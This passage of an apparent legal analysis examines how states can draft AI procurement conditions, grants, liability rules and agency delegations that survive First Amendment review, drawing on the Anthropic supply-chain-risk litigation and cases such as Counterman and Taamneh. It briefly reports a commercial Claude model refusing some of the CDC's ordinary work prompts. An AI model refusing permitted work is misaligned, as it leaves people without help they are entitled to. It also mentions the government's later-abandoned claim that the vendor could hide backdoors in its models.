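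There is also a problem that has nothing to do with speech. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The Supreme Court held that the state was regulating labor relations, which federal law reserved to others, and that it couldn't escape this by calling the policy a purchasing decision. If Congress ever blocks states from regulating AI developers, a condition on a company's entire business would be exposed to the same argument. The senator can follow the product instead:

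> The vendor shall run the tests in Exhibit A on the model it supplies, on any earlier model from which it built that model, and on each update before installing it.

The hospitals have a practical reason to ask for this, because a model can inherit dangerous abilities from the one it was built on. The revised condition won't cover a more powerful model that the company keeps for its own use.

The third condition is almost a copy of the one in *AOSI*:

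> The vendor shall adopt a public policy stating that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and needs strict regulation.

A court would very likely strike this down. Justice Scalia's argument has some appeal here, since a state might reasonably doubt that a company that scoffs at a danger will guard against it. But the state can check the company's security and test results without asking what it believes. If the state wants hospital staff to hear its own view, it can provide the words:

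> When a state employee opens the model, the vendor shall display the safety notice in Exhibit B. The notice shall identify the state as its author.

### Grants, tax credits and public computing

Grants raise the same questions as contracts, but they often go to researchers whose work consists of publishing. *Rust* itself warned that universities are a traditional place for free expression, where the government has less power to attach conditions. In 1991 a federal trial judge in Washington applied that warning to an artificial-heart study at Stanford. The government's contract required its approval before researchers published preliminary findings, and the judge held that the requirement violated the First Amendment. An AI grant that lets officials approve papers on dangerous capabilities would invite a similar suit. The senator can attach the condition to the models:

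> A recipient shall test each model it trains with grant money and give the agency the results. This section does not limit what a recipient may publish.

That leaves a researcher free to publish something dangerous. The agency can best protect against this by choosing its projects carefully, since *Rust* lets it decline to fund work on models that design pathogens, for example.

A small grant shouldn't carry a condition on everything the recipient does. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. Under the ban, a station that got 1 percent of its income from the grants could not use the other 99 percent to pay for an editorial. A start-up with a $50,000 grant could raise the same objection if the state used the money to control the output of all its models.

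Tax breaks get similar treatment. California once denied a property-tax exemption to veterans who wouldn't sign a loyalty oath, and in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) the Court treated the lost exemption as a penalty for speech. A tax credit that required a company to endorse the state's view of AI would fail for the same reason. A credit for spending on security asks for no opinion:

> A company may claim a credit equal to 20 percent of what it spends to protect model weights from theft.

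A company that spends $50 million would get $10 million back. A credit also doesn't help a young company that owes no tax, unless the state pays the credit in cash.

Public computing gives a state a third source of influence, because few universities can afford the machines needed to train a large model. SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. As the owner, the state can set rules for using its machines, and a rule that users secure and test whatever they train there defines the terms of the program. The state still couldn't reject applicants for thinking AI risk is exaggerated. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a public university that paid printing costs for student publications could not refuse to pay for a Christian one because of its viewpoint.

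The table gives predictions for the three sample conditions.

| Form of support | Secure the weights | Test every model the company makes | Endorse the state's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Strong, for the model sold | Exposed | Very likely to fail |
| Grant | Strong, for models the grant pays for | Exposed, especially if the grant is small | Very likely to fail |
| Tax credit | Strong, if the credit pays for security | Exposed, unless the credit only reimburses testing | Very likely to fail |
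| Public computing | Strong, for models trained on the cluster | Exposed | Very likely to fail |

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The largest recent dispute over a condition in an AI contract began with the vendor's own restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working for the military in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let defense customers do things that it forbade to the public, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits, because Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts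 and couldn't change or shut down a model running on the department's systems.

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of them except the two prohibitions. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and it argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. The two sides exchanged drafts for months while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his case in an essay and a newspaper interview.

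On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of sensitive defense purchases. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

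The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

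In early March the department issued formal designations under two procurement statutes, section 3252 and section 4713. Anthropic challenged the first in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the San Francisco case on August 27, 2026. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for it. The government can then try to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

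Lin rejected the government's claim that contract negotiations involve no protected speech. She relied on *Vullo*, where the government also couldn't avoid the First Amendment by saying it had targeted business relationships. Amodei's public arguments about how the government should use AI were speech on a matter of public concern.

The evidence of motive came mostly from the government's own documents. In a four-page memo that supplied the whole rationale for the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of hidden backdoors, a claim the government later abandoned. The day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin could not reconcile this with a real fear of sabotage.

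She then decided that the government didn't deserve the extra latitude that *Umbehr* gives it as a customer, because it had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stop dealing with the company, which she saw as an exercise of sovereign power. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test. She also found that it had denied Anthropic due process and exceeded its powers under section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

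Lin left the department free to choose another vendor. She didn't decide Anthropic's additional claim that the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and four other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, had supported Anthropic's request for judgment in a friend-of-the-court brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

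Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives the opposing view from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agrees that a company may criticize the government but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. In the majority's reasoning on speech, reprinted by Reason, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the department's action had harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the action.

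Katsas's argument depends on the order of events. Anthropic had promoted AI safety limits since its founding, yet the department kept buying from it during 2024 and 2025. Talks continued after Amodei's essay in January 2026, and the department acted only after Anthropic's final refusal of the contract term. Katsas thought Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was mainly about the refusal, and he concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorize the designation, so she didn't reach the First Amendment question.

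| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Was Anthropic's advocacy protected? | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Designation remains in force |

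The difference in scope explains part of the conflict. A failed negotiation is a natural reason to exclude a product from military systems, but it hardly explains why a company that sells boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Only Lin was reviewing the order that required this. But the judges also disagreed about motive, and Lin's view is more convincing because the department's own memo listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the designation. The government had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so signing the contract wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

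The majority's reading of the statute may affect other vendors more than its reading of the First Amendment. The petition for rehearing quotes the majority as saying that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The same is true of nearly every AI vendor. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the statute against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticizes the uncertainty this creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision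 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

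### Writing a condition that survives both rulings

Both courts accepted that a government may stop buying from a company that refuses its terms. The senator should therefore tie each condition to performance of the contract, and also limit what happens to a vendor that says no:

> If a vendor declines or breaks a term of this contract, the agency may end the contract or choose another vendor. The agency may not use that refusal or breach as a reason to exclude the vendor from unrelated state work or to ask others to stop dealing with it.

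The second sentence keeps the state acting as a customer. It also reduces the pressure on companies to comply, since a large company may not care about losing one hospital contract. The state can still use its ordinary process to exclude contractors that commit fraud or repeatedly fail to perform, as long as it gives them notice and a chance to respond.

The record should show a disagreement about terms and nothing else:

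> Before ending a contract under this section, the agency shall tell the vendor in writing which term the vendor declined or broke and give it 30 days to reply. The agency may not consider the vendor's public statements about AI or the state.

A clause like this can't stop the governor from insulting the vendor online the night before the contract decision. Katsas was willing to look past such rhetoric, but Lin treated it as some of the best evidence of motive, and a drafter can't know which approach the next judge will take. Lin read officials' emails as well as their memos, so those who decide on the contract should leave the vendor's opinions out of both.

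### Conditions on what a model says

The federal government has also used its purchasing power to influence models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

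If this rule applied to all chatbots, it would be content-based and probably viewpoint-based. As a purchase condition, it has a respectable defense under *Rust*, because an agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits may insist on accurate, nonpartisan answers. But a developer usually trains one model for all its customers. If it has to change the training to win a federal contract, the condition also changes the answers that private customers get, and the developer could argue, as in *AOSI*, that the government is controlling speech outside the contract. That argument is easier to make when the condition names one side's ideas as dogma.

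In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that made the order easier to defend. The guidance relies heavily on documents, telling agencies to ask vendors for items such as their acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Vendors can supply these without retraining the model. The senator could use the same method for safety by asking vendors to explain how they tested a model, without telling them what the model must say.

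In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a standard AI clause that went further. It would have licensed the government to use a vendor's system for any lawful purpose and prohibited the system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

The government has a legitimate complaint about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is also usually following its developer's policy, because few laws require the refusal. Under the proposed clause, a vendor might have to remove it for federal users. A narrower term would meet the agency's need:

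> The vendor shall provide a way for authorized employees to obtain answers that they need for their work and that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The vendor need not change the model for anyone else.

When a contract allows "all lawful uses," a legislature that wants to keep a safeguard has to make the dangerous use unlawful. Only Congress can do that for the military's use of AI.

### Federal money and state AI laws

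The federal government can also attach conditions about state AI laws to the money it gives states. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose eligibility for part of a $42.5 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. The order also told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

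A state challenging these conditions would rely on the limits on Congress's spending power rather than on free speech. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the program's purpose. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress couldn't threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make the state expand the program, because the threat left the state no real choice.

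The broadband condition looks vulnerable. Congress created the program to connect homes to the internet, and a state could argue that AI safety has little to do with laying cable and that Congress never authorized the condition. The administration argues that conflicting state rules hold back the services that run on those networks. But even a weak threat can delay a bill, because legislators have to consider that the state might lose money over a law that may take years to defend.

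The same order called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave alone a state's rules for its own purchase and use of AI. If Congress passed such a law, the senator's hospital contract could stay in effect even if the rest of her bill were overridden.

### What buying power can't do

These conditions bind only companies that want the government's money. Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep two restrictions, and a company with weaker safeguards could also decline a state contract to avoid adopting stronger ones. A developer that publishes its weights for free may never sign a government contract. Most states are also small customers. Several could adopt the same terms and buy together, but a start-up trying to build a more powerful model might still ignore those terms.

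Commitments that companies make freely also raise no First Amendment issue. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Vullo* would matter if officials had threatened the companies to get the accord. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could stop complying without penalty. An agency could make the same commitments binding on its own vendors by writing them into its contracts.

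The buyer's freedom also works in both directions. A state that may demand strong safeguards may demand weak ones after the next election, and the Pentagon used its purchasing power to ask for fewer restrictions. Changing a contract form takes one official, while changing a statute takes a vote. The senator can at least restrain her own state:

> No state agency may require a vendor to remove or weaken a safeguard against catastrophic harm as a condition of a contract, grant or other benefit.

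This restriction raises no First Amendment problem because it limits only the state. It would need an exception for laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and it would not bind the federal government, which buys far more.

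## Requiring knowledge or recklessness before liability attaches

A company that never sells to the state can ignore every contract term, so the senator also wants developers to pay when their models contribute to a disaster. Her first attempt is short:

> A developer is liable for any catastrophic harm that its model helps someone cause.

Under strict liability, a developer would be liable for harm no matter how careful it had been or what it had known. States often hold sellers of contaminated food strictly liable. But when words cause the harm, the First Amendment usually requires proof of scienter, a state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness.

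### The unread novel

In 1956 a Los Angeles court sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail for selling a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*, he hadn't read it and didn't know that the authorities considered it obscene. He was still liable because the California courts read the city's ordinance as punishing anyone who kept an obscene book in a shop. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959), although it assumed that the novel was obscene and therefore unprotected.

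Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who faces jail for any obscene book in his shop will stock only books he has inspected, and he can inspect only so many. The public will then lose lawful books, which the state has no power to ban, along with the obscene ones. This is a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech for fear of liability.

Los Angeles compared its ordinance to food laws. Brennan answered that a state may make food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but that freedom of speech prevents it from treating booksellers the same way. He wasn't worried that booksellers would lie about what they had read, because a court can infer from the circumstances that a seller knew a book's contents.

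The senator's clause would give a developer the same incentives. Nobody can read every answer a model might give, so a cautious developer would make the model refuse most questions about infectious disease, and nurses and virologists would lose answers that no state could forbid. The state could reply that a chatbot is a product, more like food than a book. That argument is strong when no message is involved, as when an AI system controlling a water plant shuts it down, but much weaker when an attacker followed a model's written instructions. In *Garcia*, the claims against Character.AI went forward only to the extent that they rested on the app's design rather than its ideas.

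Requiring knowledge doesn't cure every defect. Justice Hugo Black agreed that Smith should go free, but he complained that legislatures could now save old censorship laws by adding a few words. A scienter requirement protects the lawful speech that surrounds an unprotected category, but it can't make protected speech punishable. A ban on knowingly explaining published virology would still face strict scrutiny.

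### The ladder of fault

Courts rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are and require different levels for different kinds of speech.

| Level | The defendant | What courts have decided about speech |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Is liable whatever it knew | Not enough for obscenity or defamation |
| Negligence | Should have been aware of a substantial risk | Often enough for false statements about private individuals; not enough for threats |
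| Recklessness | Was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | Enough for threats, and for false statements about public figures |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain of the result | Enough for obscenity; the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether less would do |
| Intent | Wanted the result | Required for incitement, although knowledge may also be enough |

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) gives the fullest recent explanation of these differences. From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages were banal, others suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. Colorado convicted him by proving that a reasonable person would have found the messages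 threatening, without having to prove that he understood this himself.

In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the First Amendment requires proof that the speaker had some awareness that the statements were threatening. The First Amendment doesn't protect threats because they frighten their targets, whatever the sender was thinking. But people will avoid lawful speech if they worry that they or a court might misjudge where the line is, or that a lawsuit would cost too much even if they won. Requiring proof of awareness makes them less likely to censor themselves.

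Kagan then chose recklessness as the required mental state, which for threats means that the speaker knows others could take his words as a threat and sends them anyway. Each more demanding standard lets more guilty people escape and, she presumed, adds less protection for lawful speech than the one before. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that Counterman's conviction was invalid but would not have approved recklessness for all threat cases. Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

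Incitement requires more than recklessness because it is so close to political protest, and the Court had once let governments jail dissenters for advocacy. Instructions for growing a pathogen are far from political protest, which suggests that recklessness might be enough for an AI law too. Kagan also noted that commercial speech is harder to chill than other speech, and a state could argue that a company earning billions won't be frightened into silence. But most of a chatbot's answers are not advertisements, and Brennan had rejected the idea that selling books for profit reduces their protection.

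A footnote in *Counterman* may matter more for AI than the holding. It notes that everyone in the case agreed a speaker must at least know what the message contains, so someone who delivers a sealed envelope is not liable for a threat inside that he doesn't know about. A developer is in roughly the same position with almost every answer its model gives.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

When an attacker uses a model, the developer is at most a helper, so the closest guide is the law on aiding and abetting.

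The leading speech case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual. In March 1993, a contract killer named James Perry followed the manual when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that the son had received in a settlement. The victims' families sued Paladin. The court treated step-by-step instruction in killing as help with a crime, so it did not apply the incitement test, which protects people who merely advocate lawbreaking.

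Paladin's state of mind was unusually easy to establish because, for the purposes of its motion, the company had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. It had no specific knowledge of the crime Perry was planning, according to the U.S. District Court's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which the appeals court reversed. The appeals court thought a jury could find intent even without the concession, partly because the manual called itself an instruction book on murder and repeatedly urged readers to carry out a killing.

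The Fourth Circuit also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. It had in mind those who publish to large, mixed audiences, which would include a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. *Rice* would support a state's suit against someone who trained and sold a model for making weapons much more strongly than a suit against a company that knows only that some of its users are dangerous, as every company does.

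*Taamneh* dealt with that kind of general knowledge. After ISIS attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, a victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal law that allows suits against people who knowingly give terrorists substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms and had removed too little of its material.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court started from an earlier case in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner kept the books for his stolen goods and may have known nothing about that break-in. A court held her liable for the death because she knew he was committing property crimes, had helped substantially, and could have foreseen violence. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, thought the platforms sued in *Taamneh* were very different.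 He reasoned that if any assistance were enough, ordinary merchants could become liable for whatever customers did with their goods.

The Court ruled for the companies. According to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and required the defendant to have aided the specific attack that injured the plaintiffs. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* takes the main holding to be that generalized knowledge that terrorists use a service open to everyone isn't enough for liability.

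*Taamneh* interpreted one federal statute, so a legislature may write a different rule into a new one. But a court would probably apply similar principles if an AI bill punished "aiding" an attack without defining the word. Under *Taamneh*, the law doesn't usually punish people for failing to act, but it can when they had an independent duty to act. The senator's proposed duties to test models and secure weights could qualify.

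### What must the developer know?

A drafter can deal with the sealed-envelope problem by choosing carefully what the developer has to know. The narrowest version concerns a particular exchange:

> A developer that knows its model is helping a user plan a mass-casualty attack shall cut off that user's access.

This rule is very safe from a First Amendment challenge because the developer has seen what the user wrote and its help is closely tied to a crime. But the rule covers very little, because hardly anyone at the company reads users' conversations, and a company that doesn't monitor them won't learn what they contain. If the developer has published the weights, the user may also be running the model at home, where the developer can't cut off access.

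The second version moves the knowledge back to the time of release:

> A developer is liable for a mass-casualty attack if its own tests showed before release that the model gives substantial help with such attacks, it released the model without reasonable safeguards against that help, and the help contributed to the attack.

The developer no longer has to foresee any particular answer. Brennan's objection that nobody can read everything is much weaker here, because one set of tests can show what a model can do. A challenger would say that this is still only general knowledge, like the platforms' knowledge about ISIS, and would quote the Fourth Circuit's warning. The state could answer that a measured result about one product is much more specific than knowing that bad people use the internet. Requiring an actual attack and a missing safeguard also brings the clause closer to the malpractice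 suits that *Chiles* distinguished from the therapy ban. The clause still penalizes the developer partly for what its model tells people, so it carries a real risk in court.

The third version uses recklessness:

> A developer is liable for a mass-casualty attack if it consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its model would help someone carry it out.

This covers warnings from outside the company's own laboratory, such as a letter from a university researcher or an incident involving the previous model. *Counterman* supports the level of fault, although it involved a man who knew exactly what he had written. The word "unjustifiable" makes the result harder to predict, because a jury has to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers. A company can't be sure how that will come out, and uncertainty is what makes people hold back lawful speech. The senator can reduce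 it by naming the kind of proof she has in mind:

> Proof that a developer's tests showed the danger and that it released the model without reasonable safeguards is evidence of conscious disregard.

### One attack under every rule

Suppose a developer gives volunteers laboratory tasks and finds that those using its new model succeed three times as often as those using a search engine. Its safety team recommends blocking detailed questions about pathogens, but the chief executive wants to beat a competitor and releases the model without the block. Months later a man grows a pathogen with the model's help and kills 300 people. The table also covers what would happen if the developer had never run the tests.

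| Rule | Tested, saw the danger, released | Never tested | First Amendment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | High |
| Negligence | Liable | Probably liable, if careful developers test | Moderate to high |
| Reckless disregard of a known risk | Probably liable | Liable only if it had other warnings | Moderate |
| Knowledge of a dangerous capability | Liable | Not liable | Moderate |
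| Knowledge of the specific help | Not liable, unless the company knew of the man's plan | The same | Low |
| Intent to help an attacker | Not liable | Not liable | Lowest |

The last column is a prediction, and it assumes that the attack depended on what the model told the man. The prediction for negligence is especially uncertain. Courts accept a negligence standard in suits over false statements about private individuals, but the Supreme Court rejected it for threats in *Counterman*, and instructions for a weapon resemble neither kind of speech.

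Small differences in wording can decide a case. A bill might punish a developer that "knowingly assists an attack". Under Justice Kagan's definition, people know a result when they are practically certain it will follow. A chief executive who knew what the model could do, but wasn't practically certain that anyone would use it to kill, would probably escape a clause that required knowledge of the attack but be liable under one that required knowledge of the capability.

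### Texas's intent rule and Illinois's proposed shield

Texas chose intent, the most demanding mental-state requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reports that Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in June 2025, after its sponsor had dropped a bill modeled on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The act's text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or criminal activity.

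Requiring intent makes this ban easier to defend, but the ban may still cover some protected speech, and it misses some dangerous instruction. Incitement also requires that lawless action be imminent and likely, and the Texas ban requires neither. Someone who built a chatbot to encourage peaceful trespassing at a protest could violate the act, even though the First Amendment would often protect a person who gave the same encouragement. The ban also targets advocacy, so it misses a model that calmly explains how to grow a pathogen without inciting or encouraging anyone. *Rice* distinguished advocacy from instruction, and the Fourth Circuit held there that the state could punish instruction.

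The developer in the pathogen case would not be liable under the act. It didn't intend the attack, and the act separately protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The victims' families also couldn't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. He must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, and the penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

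Another clause forbids reading the act to impose any requirement that adversely affects free speech. A court could use this to interpret the ban narrowly and reject a facial challenge. But a developer can't determine from the clause in advance which systems the ban covers, and defendants will routinely cite it.

Illinois's SB 3444 would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The proposed bill is separate from SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed.

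A liability shield restricts nobody's speech, so SB 3444 wouldn't have to pass the First Amendment tests that the senator's bill must pass. The First Amendment therefore doesn't require its recklessness standard, which is a policy choice. In the pathogen case, the safety team's advice would be strong evidence of recklessness, and the developer would probably lose the shield. The families would still have to win under ordinary tort law. If the developer had published its documents but never tested for this danger, the shield would probably hold unless someone else had warned the company.

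### When ignorance pays

That last result points to a serious flaw in knowledge rules. They can reward a company for not finding out whether its model is dangerous. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model is dangerous, and releasing it without safeguards creates a 1 percent chance of an attack for which the developer would owe $5 billion. The expected cost is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million. Tests cost $2 million, and safeguards that remove the danger cost another $10 million.

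| Developer's choice | Expected cost if liability requires knowledge | Expected cost if the law presumes knowledge of untested dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | $50 million |
| Test, then add safeguards | $12 million | $12 million |
| Test, then release unchanged | $52 million | $52 million |

Under a plain knowledge rule, a company that cares only about money won't test, and the public bears the $50 million risk. Real companies have other reasons to test, including their reputations and their own safety frameworks, but their lawyers might still advise against an experiment that could create damaging evidence.

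Texas deals with this by protecting companies that look. A defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including tests in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The attorney general also can't collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. These provisions remove a reason to avoid testing, but the first is too generous. Read literally, it protects a company that finds a violation and does nothing about it. The senator can make the protection depend on a repair:

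> A test result is not evidence of knowledge or recklessness if the developer corrected the danger it showed before releasing the model.

The stronger remedy is to pair the knowledge rule with her bill's duty to test. A missed test should carry its own penalty, so that the state doesn't have to wait for an attack. The bill can also keep a developer from benefiting in a lawsuit from tests it skipped:

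> In a civil action, if a developer did not run a test that this act requires, the court shall presume that the developer knew what the test would have shown. The developer may rebut the presumption with evidence that it did not know.

*Smith v. California* (1959) left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate further, or to explain why he hadn't. Courts also often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company knows a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

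However, *Smith* also cited *Speiser*, the loyalty-oath case, in which the Court struck down a burden-of-proof rule because it made people censor themselves. The presumption should therefore require the developer only to produce some evidence. The state or the families should still have to persuade the jury, and the presumption should not apply in criminal cases, where a defendant doesn't have to disprove part of the crime. It should also apply only to tests that the act or the developer's own framework describes in advance, because a company can't fairly be presumed to know the result of a test that nobody had thought of.

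A company can still run an easy test and learn little. The senator's bill lets developers choose their own methods, which helps the testing duty survive in court but makes this evasion easier. A recklessness standard covers some of these cases, since a jury could find that a company chose a weak test because it already suspected what a better one would show.

A developer that tests honestly, finds no danger and releases a model that later helps a killer would owe nothing under either a recklessness rule or a knowledge rule, and the victims' families would bear the loss. A legislature that considers this unacceptable could compensate the families from a public fund. A fund would not restrict speech, but it would give developers no additional reason to be careful.

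## Leaving the details to agencies

The senator's bill has grown long, and much of it will go out of date. Her staff suggest replacing most of it with one sentence:

> The agency shall adopt rules to protect the public from catastrophic risks of AI models.

A statute that leaves the details to an agency is hard to challenge on its face if it doesn't mention a model's answers or order anyone to publish anything. A judge may refuse to hear a suit until the agency writes a rule that applies to someone. The agency can also revise its rules without waiting for a legislative vote, which is useful when a compute threshold becomes outdated within a few years. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency must examine the relevant data and explain its choice. Most states have a similar requirement, so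 a judge hearing a free-speech challenge would have an expert explanation to read.

Delegating the details to an agency postpones the free-speech problem but does not remove it. A content-based agency rule faces the same strict scrutiny as a content-based statute, and the legislature no longer controls the wording. A broad grant of power also lets officials favor companies that share the governor's politics.

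Colorado's 2026 chatbot safety law requires operators to send the attorney general an annual report that includes "any additional metrics" the attorney general considers necessary to judge their safeguards. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the statute gives no further details about the report, so the office chose to write rules that the statute didn't require. A report to the state is compelled speech, and the legislature let one official decide part of what companies must say.

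### When release needs permission

Delegation is riskiest when the agency decides whether a developer may release a model. Mark and Scher call this approval regulation and compare it to the way the federal government certifies aircraft and approves drugs. It is attractive for AI because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. But a rule that requires permission to speak is a prior restraint, which courts presume is invalid.

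The presumption is strongest when the government forbids a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart looked for proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works because he thought it met that standard. A newspaper then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The decision is the closest precedent on weapons information, but it binds no other court. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, and they doubt that a prediction about AI would be enough.

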